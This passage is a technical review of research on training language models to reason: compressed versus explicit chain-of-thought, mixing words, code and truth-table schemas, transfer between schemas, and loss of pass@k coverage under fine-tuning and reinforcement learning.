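The size of the steps in the training solutions also affects what a model can reuse. Matsutani, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Zipping the Thought*, compared three ways of writing a chain of thought. Suppose the task is to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2, subtract 4 and multiply by 6, keeping only the remainder on division by 23:

| Form | What the solution contains |
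|---|---|
| Explicit | 5 + 3 = 8; 8 × 2 = 16; 16 − 4 = 12; 12 × 6 = 3 |
| Composed, in pairs | (5 + 3) × 2 = 16; (16 − 4) × 6 = 3 |
| Implicit, in pairs | the last operation of each pair and its result: × 2 gives 16; × 6 gives 3 |

Compressed solutions are shorter, but models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters needed more training data to learn from them, and more still when the solutions combined operations into larger groups. Variety in the training problems also mattered more for compressed solutions. Repeating 6,000 problems 64 times, rather than showing them once, improved results for composed solutions but worsened them for implicit ones. Developers with little data should therefore avoid leaving operations out of the solutions.

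The researchers then tested whether models could split a pair of operations. After fine-tuning on solutions that wrote operations in pairs, two 3B models could solve longer problems with an even number of operations. They did little better than guessing when the number was odd, which leaves one operation unpaired. Reinforcement learning on problems with an odd number of operations, from 9 to 15, enabled them to solve many problems with odd numbers of 25 or more. Responses became longer and then shorter, which suggests that the models first wrote out operations one at a time, then returned to pairs with one extra step.

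This strongly supports Kong and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning can split steps that imitation had joined. But the models could presumably add and multiply before this training, so they may have learned when to write a single step rather than how to carry one out. The string experiments are more informative about learning new operations, because the function names gave no hint of what the functions did.

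Imitation can be enough to teach reusable steps when the examples include every intermediate result. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained a small eight-layer network on single facts and on questions that linked two of them. When the training solutions left out the intermediate answer, the network never learned to link facts through new pairs of relations, even after millions of training steps. With it included, the network mastered familiar pairs within about 4,000 training steps and improved substantially on new ones. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, likewise found that finer reasoning steps led to better results on new combinations, while training on answers alone failed even with more than 10 million examples. Entanglement is therefore a risk of imitation, and detailed reasoning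 steps reduce it.

### Evidence beyond artificial tasks

Most of these experiments use artificial tasks, in which researchers know every operation and can control which combinations a model sees. In ordinary mathematics, it is often unclear where one operation ends and another begins, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

The string task also differs from the equation example that motivates the theory, because an equation can have several valid solutions while a string problem specifies every operation and its order. The experiments therefore confirm that practice on combinations works, but they don't directly test whether hidden alternative solutions cause the entanglement. Some of the functions may also be duplicates, which could make some supposedly new combinations equivalent to familiar ones. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reduced set of 21, leaving out functions that duplicated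 another function on its inputs or left most strings unchanged.

Kong and colleagues compared solutions to 643 mathematics problems by Qwen3-4B, which they treat as an example of fine-tuning, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which they treat as an example of reinforcement learning. They used a language model to label the skills in each solution. The thinking model used a wider variety of two- and three-skill sequences, but longer sequences were about equally varied in both models.

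The theory predicts this result, but it is only a correlation. The thinking model is a later release, so its training probably differed in other ways. Longer solutions also tend to contain more distinct sequences, even if the model does not combine skills more flexibly. A stronger test would start from one model, vary only the skill combinations in its reinforcement learning data, and measure accuracy on mathematics problems that need new combinations.

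### Operations in the weights and stored functions

Unlike a library function, a learned operation doesn't require the model to search for it or match its inputs to an interface. Models can also learn operations that nobody knows how to program, such as recognising sarcasm. But learned operations are harder to inspect, correct and transfer than library functions.

Anyone can read the code of `smallest` and run it on chosen inputs, but an operation in the weights has no code to read. Yao and colleagues traced how their network linked two facts by replacing its internal values and checking whether the output changed, though the network was small and the facts were artificial. With a large model, people mostly have to judge an operation by its answers. An operation that works in one setting may fail in another, as the gap between familiar and new combinations in the string task shows, whereas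 `smallest` returns the same result for the same inputs wherever a program calls it.

Correcting a function may take only a few lines of code. Someone could change the modular version of `smallest` to handle moduli with shared factors, and every later call would use the corrected code. To correct a learned operation, developers have to train the model further, which changes weights that other operations also use. They may also need examples of the operation in many combinations, because when Kong and colleagues withheld operations, single-step practice did little to improve performance on longer chains.

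A stored function can also move to another model as text, as SMITH's functions did. Developers normally can't copy a learned operation on its own. They can copy all the weights, or they can train the other model on solutions that use the operation, though a model trained this way has to learn to separate the steps itself.

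## How mixing reasoning schemas in training affects accuracy and transfer

In the string experiments, researchers varied which operations a model practised together, but every solution had much the same form. Training data can also mix forms, with some solutions in words and others as programs. *MAmmoTH* (Yue, Qu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with about 260,000 mathematics solutions. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the solutions in words alone gave an average score of 32% across nine test sets, compared with 41% for the programs alone and 47.9% for both.

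These figures don't show that the mixture itself helped, because other things changed too. The full set was larger than either part (roughly 184,000 chains of thought and 70,000 programs), and the two parts covered partly different problems. In the test, the model trained on both also got a second attempt, since it wrote a program first and answered in words if the program failed to run.

### Four kinds of diversity

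Papers that recommend "diverse" training data can mean at least four different things:

| What varies | Example from the remainder problem |
|---|---|
| Problems | other remainders and moduli, or another topic |
| Wordings | "leaves 2 when divided by 3" becomes "has remainder 2 on division by 3" |
| Solutions within one schema | one chain of thought uses the shortcut through 21, another lists 3, 8, 13, 18 and 23 and tests each |
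| Schemas | a chain of thought, a search program or a modular program |

Common measures of diversity do not separate differences in wording from differences in method. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, had people judge whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach, then compared these judgements with two standard measures of the distance between texts. Light rewriting, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, was enough to make solutions with the same approach score as further apart than solutions with different approaches. A training set can therefore score as highly diverse even if it repeats the same method throughout.

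Variety within one schema can help by itself. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes training on critiques of 100 attempts at a single problem. The trained model averaged 42.2 on six mathematics tests when ten different models wrote the attempts, and 38.7 or 37.6 when one model wrote them all. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) also found in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* that solutions with more varied sequences of steps prepared models better for reinforcement learning. To show that mixing schemas helps, a mixture therefore has to outperform varied solutions in one schema, not just repetitive ones.

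### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose developers can use only 3,000 training solutions. They could train one model on 3,000 chains of thought and another on 1,000 solutions in each of three schemas. The fairest test has both models answer in the same schema. Otherwise the model trained on the mixture may score higher only because it was trained on every schema tested.

Transfer is a separate question. For training in schema a and testing in schema b, it is

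T(a → b) = accuracy in b after training in a − accuracy in b without that training

A negative value means that practice in one schema made the model worse at another.

(Methods that alternate between schemas within one solution, such as the Chain-of-Reasoning that Microsoft's *New methods boost reasoning in small and large language models* describes, don't answer the question about separate solutions.)

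### Words, code and truth tables

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason via Mixture-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, come closest to a fair comparison. In their main test set, FOLIO, a model must decide from some premises whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. They trained the model to answer in words, in code that it simulated, and in truth tables.

A truth table lists the possible combinations of true and false. The model removes those that contradict a premise and checks the conclusion in the rest. For example, if the premises are "A or B" and "if A then C", C is true in some remaining combinations and false in others, so the conclusion "C" is uncertain.

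The model wrote its own training solutions. It made ten attempts at each of 1,000 questions in each schema, and the researchers kept attempts that had the right answer and the requested form. They fine-tuned the model on these and repeated the process. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B, always tested in words:

| Training solutions | Number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Words | N | 54.7 |
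| Words, three per question | 3N | 57.1 |
| Words, code and truth tables for every question | N of each | 61.1 |
| One randomly chosen schema per question | about N in total | 49.8 |

With 3N solutions, training on the mixture scored 4 points higher than training only on solutions in words, although only a third of the mixture's solutions were in words. But the test set has 203 questions, so the lead is eight questions, and each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. The words-only baseline could also be stronger, because its three chains of thought per question came from repeated sampling and many may have used the same approach.

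The last row comes from a separate experiment, which suggests that a small training set works better with one schema. With about N solutions in total, the mixture scored 5 points lower than words alone, probably because it had too few examples of each schema.

Zheng and colleagues also tested a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, in every schema:

| Training | Tested in code | Tested in words | Tested in truth tables |
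|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 69.5 | 63.6 |
| Code | 61.6 | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| Words | 52.7 | 73.9 | 69.0 |
| Truth tables | 53.2 | 69.0 | 71.9 |
| Truth tables and code | 70.0 | 71.4 | 62.1 |
| All three | 73.9 | 76.9 | 70.0 |

Training only in code lowered accuracy when reasoning in words by 10.4 points. Training only in words lowered accuracy in code by 4.0 points but raised accuracy with truth tables by 5.4. Yet the model trained on all three schemas did better in words than the model trained only in words, and much better in code than the model trained only in code. A schema that lowers accuracy in another when used alone can apparently help as part of a mixture, perhaps because solutions in the other schemas preserve the model's skill in those schemas.

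Truth tables were an exception, since the full mixture scored slightly lower on them than truth-table training alone. The mixtures in this table also contained two or three times as many solutions as the single-schema training sets, so some of their advantage may come from extra training.

### Transfer between words, Python and solvers

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, tested every pairing of four schemas on logic tasks: natural language, ordinary Python, the theorem prover Z3, and a Python library for constraint satisfaction problems (CSPs), in which each variable has a list of possible values. The last two are solvers, so the program only states the conditions, such as `x % 3 == 2`, and the solver searches for a value that meets them.

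GPT-4o wrote the training solutions, and the researchers discarded any that failed to run or gave a wrong answer. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on one schema at a time, along with general data. Accuracy usually rose most in the schema used for training, by as much as 28.1 points for CSP. Python training transferred well to the other three schemas. CSP training improved natural-language reasoning but lowered accuracy by 15.8 points in Python and 8.9 in Z3.

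Jiang and colleagues suggest that Python transfers well because pretraining includes so much code, and that the formal languages may differ in structure. The loss in Python could also have a simpler cause. CSP solutions are Python scripts that import a special library, but the Python tests allowed only the standard library. A model trained on CSP solutions might keep importing the special library, which would crash its programs. Counting how many programs ran would show whether this happened.

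The researchers also trained a model on all four schemas together and compared it with one trained only on the general data:

| Tested in | Accuracy, general data only (%) | Accuracy, all schemas added (%) | Programs that ran (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 49.7 | 52.7 | – |
| Python | 40.0 | 44.0 | 75.4, then 83.5 |
| Z3 | 27.1 | 34.8 | 68.2, then 76.5 |
| CSP | 20.0 | 37.0 | 52.2, then 68.1 |

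Training on the mixture raised accuracy in all four schemas, including the two where training on CSP alone had lowered it. Not all of this gain reflects better reasoning. Assuming that only programs that run can give a right answer, about 53% of the Python programs that ran were correct both before and after, so the whole gain in Python came from fewer crashes. For CSP, the share rose from 38% to 54%, so the model also got better at stating the conditions. The comparison doesn't include training on just one schema with the same number of solutions, so it can't show whether mixing was the best use of the data.

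*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares a single form with a mixture by fine-tuning 14 base models on code, natural language, or equal parts of both. Either code or the mixture gave the best result on 64% of language tasks and 86% of mathematics and code-understanding tasks. But one of those two would come out best about 67% of the time by chance, so the 64% figure is no evidence that training on code helps. Because the figures combine code and the mixture, they also don't show how often the mixture won.

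### Mixed questions and mixed types of inference

Two studies from 2026 tested mixtures of other things and reached opposite results. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, wrote questions about cause and effect in three forms. A symbolic question might ask for

P(X₂ = 1 | X₁ = 1) − P(X₂ = 1 | X₁ = 0)

while the code version has a Python function that draws the same variables at random, and the version in words tells a story with the same probabilities. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B answered 35.4% of the symbolic questions correctly but only 16.1% of those in code and 19.8% of those in words.

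The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on sets of 5,000 examples each. Training on one form raised accuracy by 20.4 points on that form and by 7.6 on the other two. They ran the same kind of test with three levels of causal question, about observed patterns, the effects of an intervention, and what would have happened otherwise. A set that mixed all the forms and levels raised accuracy by an average of 23.7 points. Specialised sets raised it by an average of only 19.2 points, even on the form or level they covered.

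This is good evidence for mixing at a fixed size, but of the four kinds of diversity, the study varied problems and their wordings. Three open models wrote the solutions, and the researchers didn't ask for a different schema for each form of question.

Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, varied the type of inference. Their deduction problems ask for truth values that satisfy a formula, and their induction problems ask for the next number in a sequence. In the abduction problems, the model works backwards from a goal to facts that would explain it. After training on these abstract problems, models answered realistic questions in ordinary language. The table gives the best average for each kind of training, in percent:

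| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 58.7 | 70.1 |
| Induction | 57.6 | 69.5 |
| Abduction | 56.8 | 69.3 |
| All three | 56.1 | 69.0 |

The mixture came last for both models, though only narrowly for Qwen3-8B. On the abstract problems, training on deduction improved abduction in 9 of 16 settings, while training on abduction improved deduction in only 4.

The researchers suggest that mixing dilutes what a model learns from each type. Another possibility is that the mixture contained too much poor material. Over half of its solutions were for abduction, the type that helped least. The teacher behind the best results, Llama-3.3-70B, solved only 16% of the abduction test problems, and the researchers did not remove wrong solutions from the training data. Nearly all the solutions used reasoning in words, so the study doesn't show what would happen with a mixture of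 schemas.

### When the number of problems hardly matters

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, found almost no benefit from training on a wider range of problems. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-32B, each on 50 long chains of thought, which covered 10 problems for the first model, 25 for the second and 50 for the third. On 256 competition problems, the models scored 21.2%, 20.9% and 19.3%, respectively. With majority voting over 64 attempts, all three scored between 33% and 34%.

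The experiment compared 10 problems with five solutions each to 50 problems with one solution each, so a benefit from more problems could have cancelled a loss from fewer solutions per problem. The schema never changed, because the same reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, wrote every solution, so the result isn't evidence about whether mixing schemas helps.

Training on 50 examples probably also did little more than bring out abilities the model already had. Solutions with wrong final answers worked just as well as correct ones, and 20 examples were enough for most of the effect. Du and colleagues attribute this to the consistent structure of the solutions. They suspect that inconsistent style was one reason training on 50 solutions by human volunteers worked badly, with scores of 3.9% to 5.5%. If so, varied wording can do harm when there are few examples.

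The number of problems matters much more when a model has to learn an operation from scratch. In *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) trained small networks to replace one string of letters with another according to a rule in the prompt. With a million training examples in total, networks that saw fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, while those that saw 1,000 or more always did, even though they saw fewer examples of each rule. How much another schema helps may likewise depend on whether the model already knows it from pretraining, and most models know Python far better than truth tables or constraint libraries.

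### How a mixture could help

Mixing schemas may help because different schemas lead to different errors. When Zheng and colleagues' models reasoned in words, about two thirds of their errors came from either overlooking a possible case or concluding from "if A then B" that "if not A then not B". A truth table guards against both by listing every case. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 16.7% of the FOLIO problems in exactly one of the three schemas. That figure overstates the difference between schemas, though, because a model guessing at random among FOLIO's three possible answers is right a third of the time.

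Comparing votes over equal numbers of attempts is a better test. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, votes across the three schemas were more accurate than votes within any one of them. The benefit was largest on problems needing five to eight steps, where combining the schemas scored 73.0%, about 9 points above the average for a single schema. On easy problems, combining them slightly lowered accuracy.

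Voting can't explain why training on the mixture also helped Gemma-2-2B when it answered only in words. Practice with truth tables may have taught the model to check every case. If so, it should overlook fewer cases when answering in words than the model trained on 3N chains of thought, which researchers could check by counting these errors in both models' answers.

Training on a mixture of schemas also gives a model more options when it solves problems. For example, MAmmoTH's model switched to reasoning in words after a program failed. Researchers can measure this benefit by testing the same model twice, once with a fixed schema and once with a free choice of schema.

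Whether a model learns something from seeing the same solution in two forms is harder to test. *Parallel-SFT* (2026) has a suitable design, although it studies programming languages instead of schemas. It compares two training sets with the same 3,111 questions and the same number of solutions, about 142,000. In one set, each question has solutions in several languages, while in the other, each question appears in only one language. If only variety matters, both sets should work equally well, but if matching solutions help a model learn what they have in common, the first should work better. The same test could be run for schemas by replacing the languages with words, programs and truth tables. Zheng and colleagues' random-schema experiment came close to this, but it also cut the number of solutions, which could explain the lower score.

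## How mixing reasoning schemas affects the range of solutions a model can find

Mixing schemas can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt, but that gain is weak evidence of how many problems the model could solve in many attempts. Training often raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds while lowering the chance that at least one of a large number does, a decline researchers call loss of coverage.

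Suppose a program solves a certain problem 60% of the time and reasoning in words never does. A model that writes a program in half its attempts succeeds in 30% of them, so its chance of solving the problem within ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If training cuts the share of programs to 2%, the chance per attempt falls to 1.2% and the chance within ten attempts to 1 − 0.988¹⁰, or about 11%, even though each program the model writes is as likely to work as before.

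Average accuracy can rise at the same time. Suppose that for every problem only one of the two schemas works, again with probability 0.6, and that training leads the model to use a single schema in 98% of its attempts at each problem:

| How the model chooses | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved within ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each schema half the time | 30 | 97 |
| Mostly one schema, the right one for 60% of problems | 36 | 65 |
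| Mostly one schema, the right one for every problem | 59 | over 99 |

Settling on one schema therefore does harm only where the model settles on the wrong one.

### Forks in the road

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, attribute the loss to a pattern in training data that they call a fork in the road. A fork is a point in a solution where several ways to continue would work, but the preceding text doesn't give the model enough information to learn which one to take. Training solutions usually show the path that worked but not why it was chosen. They hypothesize that the model then learns to choose based on irrelevant details of the problem, grows confident in those choices and stops trying the alternatives.

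The first test uses chains of equations. A small example is finding e given a = 5, b = a + 2, c = a + 3, d = b + 4 and e = c + 1. A forward solution starts at a and can continue with b or c, but only c leads to e. A reverse solution starts from e = c + 1, substitutes c = a + 3 to get e = a + 4, and then substitutes a = 5 to get e = 9. Each step in reverse has only one possible substitution, because each variable has only one definition.

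The real problems had two branches of ten steps. The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, on 6,400 of these problems for 16 epochs (passes through the training data). Both models soon solved almost every problem when trained on reverse solutions, regardless of how many attempts they were allowed. When they were trained on forward solutions, their accuracy on a single attempt kept improving, but coverage rose at first and then fell. By the end, these models were highly confident in their first step whether it was right or wrong, and listing the same equations in a different order could change which branch they took.

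In the forward problems, working back from e shows that c is the right branch. But the model would have to do this before writing its first step, and the training solutions never show it. When the researchers added a sentence that listed the variables on the path, from the target back to the start, and then named the branch to take, the loss disappeared. The smaller model solved 93% of problems with one attempt and nearly all with 32. Because the added sentence in effect has the model do the reverse search first, the result shows that writing out the search prevents the loss, but a vaguer reason for choosing the branch might not.

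### Both schemas for each problem, or one schema each

Solutions can also branch at the choice between words and code. Nguyen and colleagues built two training sets of solutions to GSM8K questions, each with half the solutions in words and half in Python. One set had a solution in only one schema for each question, while the other had solutions in both. They then sampled 64 answers to every test question.

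With one schema per question, accuracy on a single attempt rose throughout training, while coverage at large k rose and then fell sharply. With both schemas for every question, coverage stayed nearly stable. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model showed the same pattern as the smaller models in the main experiment.

To see why, the researchers measured the share of answers to each test question that used code. In the first design, this share moved towards 0 or 1 during training, so the model came to answer some questions almost always in code and others almost always in words. In the second design, the shares stayed much more balanced.

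The training objective helps to explain the difference. Let q be the probability that the model chooses code for a particular question. If the training data has one solution of each kind, the average loss from that choice is

−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.5. If the only solution is in code, the loss is −log q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1. A model that can't tell the questions apart would still do best with q = 0.5. But any detail that helps it remember which questions had code reduces the loss further, so training over many epochs encourages it to pick up such details. It then applies them to new questions, where they have nothing to do with which schema works.

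The GSM8K comparison doesn't rule out another explanation. Training on two solutions per question might preserve coverage even if both are written in words, because the model can't memorise a single one. A third training set, with two solutions in the same schema for every question, would have tested this.

### Several solutions help only if they differ

In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) ran a similar control on programming problems. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write five solutions to each problem, showing it the earlier ones and telling it to produce something different. They then removed the earlier solutions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on all five, without checking whether they were correct. Pass@100 rose by 10.8 to 12.5 points on three benchmarks. When the model wrote the five solutions independently, fine-tuning on them changed pass@100 by only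 +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points.

All of these solutions were programs, so a developer can widen coverage without mixing schemas. But with this method, accuracy on a single attempt fell by about 2 points on two of the benchmarks and from 35.7% to 29.3% on the third. The trained model overtook the original once it had two or three attempts.

Results for reasoning in words are similar but smaller. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 300 solutions at a time. They measured how much two solutions differ by having a model summarise each one as a few steps, matching every step of the shorter summary to the closest step of the longer one, and averaging the distances. The table gives pass@16 on the hardest problems in a mathematics test:

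| Training set | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|
| 300 problems, one solution each | 77.4 |
| 100 problems, three random solutions each | 77.2 |
| 100 problems, three solutions chosen to differ | 77.4 |
| 100 problems whose solutions differ most, three random solutions each | 78.4 |
| 100 problems whose solutions differ most, three solutions chosen to differ | 79.3 |

Training on three solutions per problem worked no better than training on one unless the researchers also chose problems whose solutions used varied strategies. The training set with three solutions per problem and problems chosen this way kept its lead after a later stage of reinforcement learning. For 58% of the candidate problems, all of the available solutions (at least ten per problem) followed essentially the same strategy. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports a similar result for board games, where fine-tuning on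 several optimal moves per position partly prevented a model's play from narrowing.

### What reinforcement learning does to the choice

Nguyen and colleagues also applied GRPO to models fine-tuned on the equation problems for one epoch. Coverage fell with forward solutions but held steady with reverse ones. They did not repeat this check with words and code.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) studied that choice but did not compare the two ways of arranging the data. They pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text that included solutions in words and in two styles of code, then used reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions. Within the first epoch, a 150-million-parameter model was writing almost all its solutions in one style of code. Its single-attempt accuracy rose, but its pass@64 ended slightly lower. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the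 original model, it still wrote some solutions in words and pass@64 stayed stable, with little loss of single-attempt accuracy.

The style a model settles on isn't always the most accurate one. Doubling the amount of one code dataset in pretraining led the model to settle on that dataset's style, even though the other was more accurate, and its final score was lower. Model size also mattered, since a model with 1 billion parameters and the same training data settled on solutions written in words.

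Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to choose the right method for a problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used two kinds of arithmetic problem, one asking for the result of a series of operations and the other giving the result and asking for the starting number. Their fine-tuning data solved each problem either forwards or backwards, picked at random. The fine-tuned model also chose between the methods at random, but after reinforcement learning it used the suitable one and scored at least 95% on both kinds of problem. Models trained on only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%. The model could learn a rule for choosing because the wording of each problem shows which kind it is, as in the last row of the first table.

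Reinforcement learning does not always reduce coverage. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), single-attempt accuracy rose by 7.2 points while pass@256 changed by no more than 0.4 points. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that GRPO raised pass@256 from 57.8% to 60.0% for Qwen3-1.7B, and that training with guidance from a teacher raised it to 70.0%. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the number of AIME problems a Qwen model solved with 1,024 attempts per problem fell from 27 to 25 out of 30 on one year's competition and rose from 23 to 25 on the next year's.

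### Bringing back suppressed solutions

If training suppresses alternatives without erasing them, a different way of sampling might recover them. Nguyen and colleagues changed only how the first token of each solution is chosen. They picked it at random, with equal probability, from the eight most probable first tokens, then let the model continue as usual. On GSM8K, this gave much better coverage late in training than ordinary sampling.

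They also compared it with raising the temperature. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-0.5B solved:

| Sampling method | 1 epoch, 1 attempt | 1 epoch, 64 attempts | 8 epochs, 1 attempt | 8 epochs, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied first token | 36 | 92 | 42 | 91 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 25 | 88 | 41 | 90 |
| Temperature 1.6 | 4 | 48 | 35 | 91 |

Varying the first token was clearly better after one epoch. After eight epochs, when ordinary sampling had lost coverage, sampling at a temperature of 1.3 did almost as well. The experiment supports the idea that the model can still produce the lost solutions, but it doesn't show that varying the first token is the only way to recover them.

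The first token of a response has a surprisingly large influence on models distilled from DeepSeek R1. Asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, an 8-billion-parameter model started with "First", worked straight through and answered 116. When the researchers made it start with "Okay", it repeatedly checked its work and reached the correct answer, 146. The same word can also lead to a wrong answer. A smaller model correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece when it started with "The", but when it started with "Okay", its reasoning led it to answer Thessaloniki.

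Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, conclude that changes at the sampling stage can't solve the problem alone. They followed the Olmo 3 models through each stage of training and found that fine-tuning on reasoning from two teacher models removed 62% of the variety in meaning among the outputs. Turning off the written reasoning did not bring it back. They tested a different change from Nguyen and colleagues and measured the variety of the final responses, leaving out the reasoning, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Less varied responses also don't necessarily mean less coverage, since every model in their study solved 94% to 97% of GSM8K questions within 16 attempts.

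### Rewarding changes of approach within an attempt

An early choice matters less if the model can abandon it before answering. Liang and colleagues encourage this with a method called DiScO, which rewards candidate answers and changes of approach (transitions), the two features they count as "thinking schemata". Both occur within a single chain of thought, so DiScO doesn't mix reasoning schemas.

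The first piece of evidence is that, among several models tested on three competition benchmarks, those whose solutions contained more transitions and candidates tended to be more accurate. The models also differ in size and training, so this correlation can't show that changing approach causes better answers.

The training experiment is a more direct test. The researchers fine-tuned distilled Qwen models on 840 solutions with transitions and candidates marked, then used GRPO with 2 points for a correct answer, up to 1 for the right format, and a diversity reward of

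0.1 × candidates + 0.1 × transitions + 0.2 × different candidates + 0.3 × correct candidates

with a limit of 20 on the number of transitions and 15 on each of the other counts. These weights seem risky. Leaving format aside, a correct solution with one candidate and no transitions earns 2.6 points, while a wrong one with ten different candidates and ten transitions earns 4. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this much, since its responses were only 7% to 14% longer than the original model's, and reviewers judged 83% of a sample of its marked transitions to be real changes of approach.

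DiScO averaged 80.4% over five mathematics sets with the 7B model and 88.2% with the 32B model, compared with 73.8% and 82.3% for GRPO from the same starting point but without the diversity reward. Without a technique that lets the model continue when it runs out of space, DiScO's averages fall to 78.3% and 87.4%. Nearly all of the 32B model's lead over GRPO comes from nine more correct answers on two AIME sets of 30 problems each.

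DiScO also improved coverage somewhat. With eight attempts, the 7B DiScO model scored 1.3 to 5.2 points higher than the original distilled model on three competition sets. As the number of attempts grew, the model trained without the diversity reward scored closer to the original, while the DiScO model kept its lead.

### The format of training questions

A model can also learn how to approach problems from the way questions are presented. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train 7B models on the same mathematics questions, either with five answer options or with none. It also compared mathematics with general knowledge, using multiple-choice questions for both. GPT-4o then classified the models' reasoning on six scales, such as whether it worked from the general to the particular.

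Question format changed the reasoning much more than subject did. The difference between formats reached 1.5 on Cohen's d, where 0.8 counts as large, while the difference between subjects stayed below 0.2. Models trained on multiple-choice questions tended to survey several possibilities early and answer concisely. Those trained without answer options followed one path and kept checking it, using the word "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the multiple-choice models.

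The study measured reasoning style, not coverage, but it suggests a risk for mixed training data. If most programs answer open-ended questions and most natural-language solutions answer multiple-choice questions, a model may learn to choose its schema by the question's format.

### What this means for training data

Developers who can check many attempts should probably give each problem a solution in every schema that suits it, instead of dividing the problems among schemas. Combining existing datasets can easily create such a division by accident, as in MAmmoTH, where the solutions in words and the programs covered partly different problems. If one schema is clearly better for a problem, the solution could explain why before using it. That worked for the equation problems, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't try it with words and code.

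Single-attempt accuracy kept rising while coverage fell, so developers can't use it to detect the loss. They need to track pass@k at large k during training, along with each schema's share of the answers to each problem. Coverage matters less when users see only one answer and nothing can check it. In that case, the drop in single-attempt accuracy that Fithian and colleagues found may not be worth accepting.

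The direct comparison between one schema per problem and both used only GSM8K and models with at most 7 billion parameters, and it covered only words and code. None of these experiments includes modular programs or reusable functions. DecompRL widens the search by recombining functions, but every solution it produces is a modular program. A model with a library must also choose whether to call a stored function, write a new one or solve the problem from scratch. If its training data shows only one of these options for each problem, it might call a faulty function in every attempt. Researchers could test this by training one model on all three options for every problem and another on one option per problem, with the same number of solutions, and comparing their coverage on problems where some stored functions fail.
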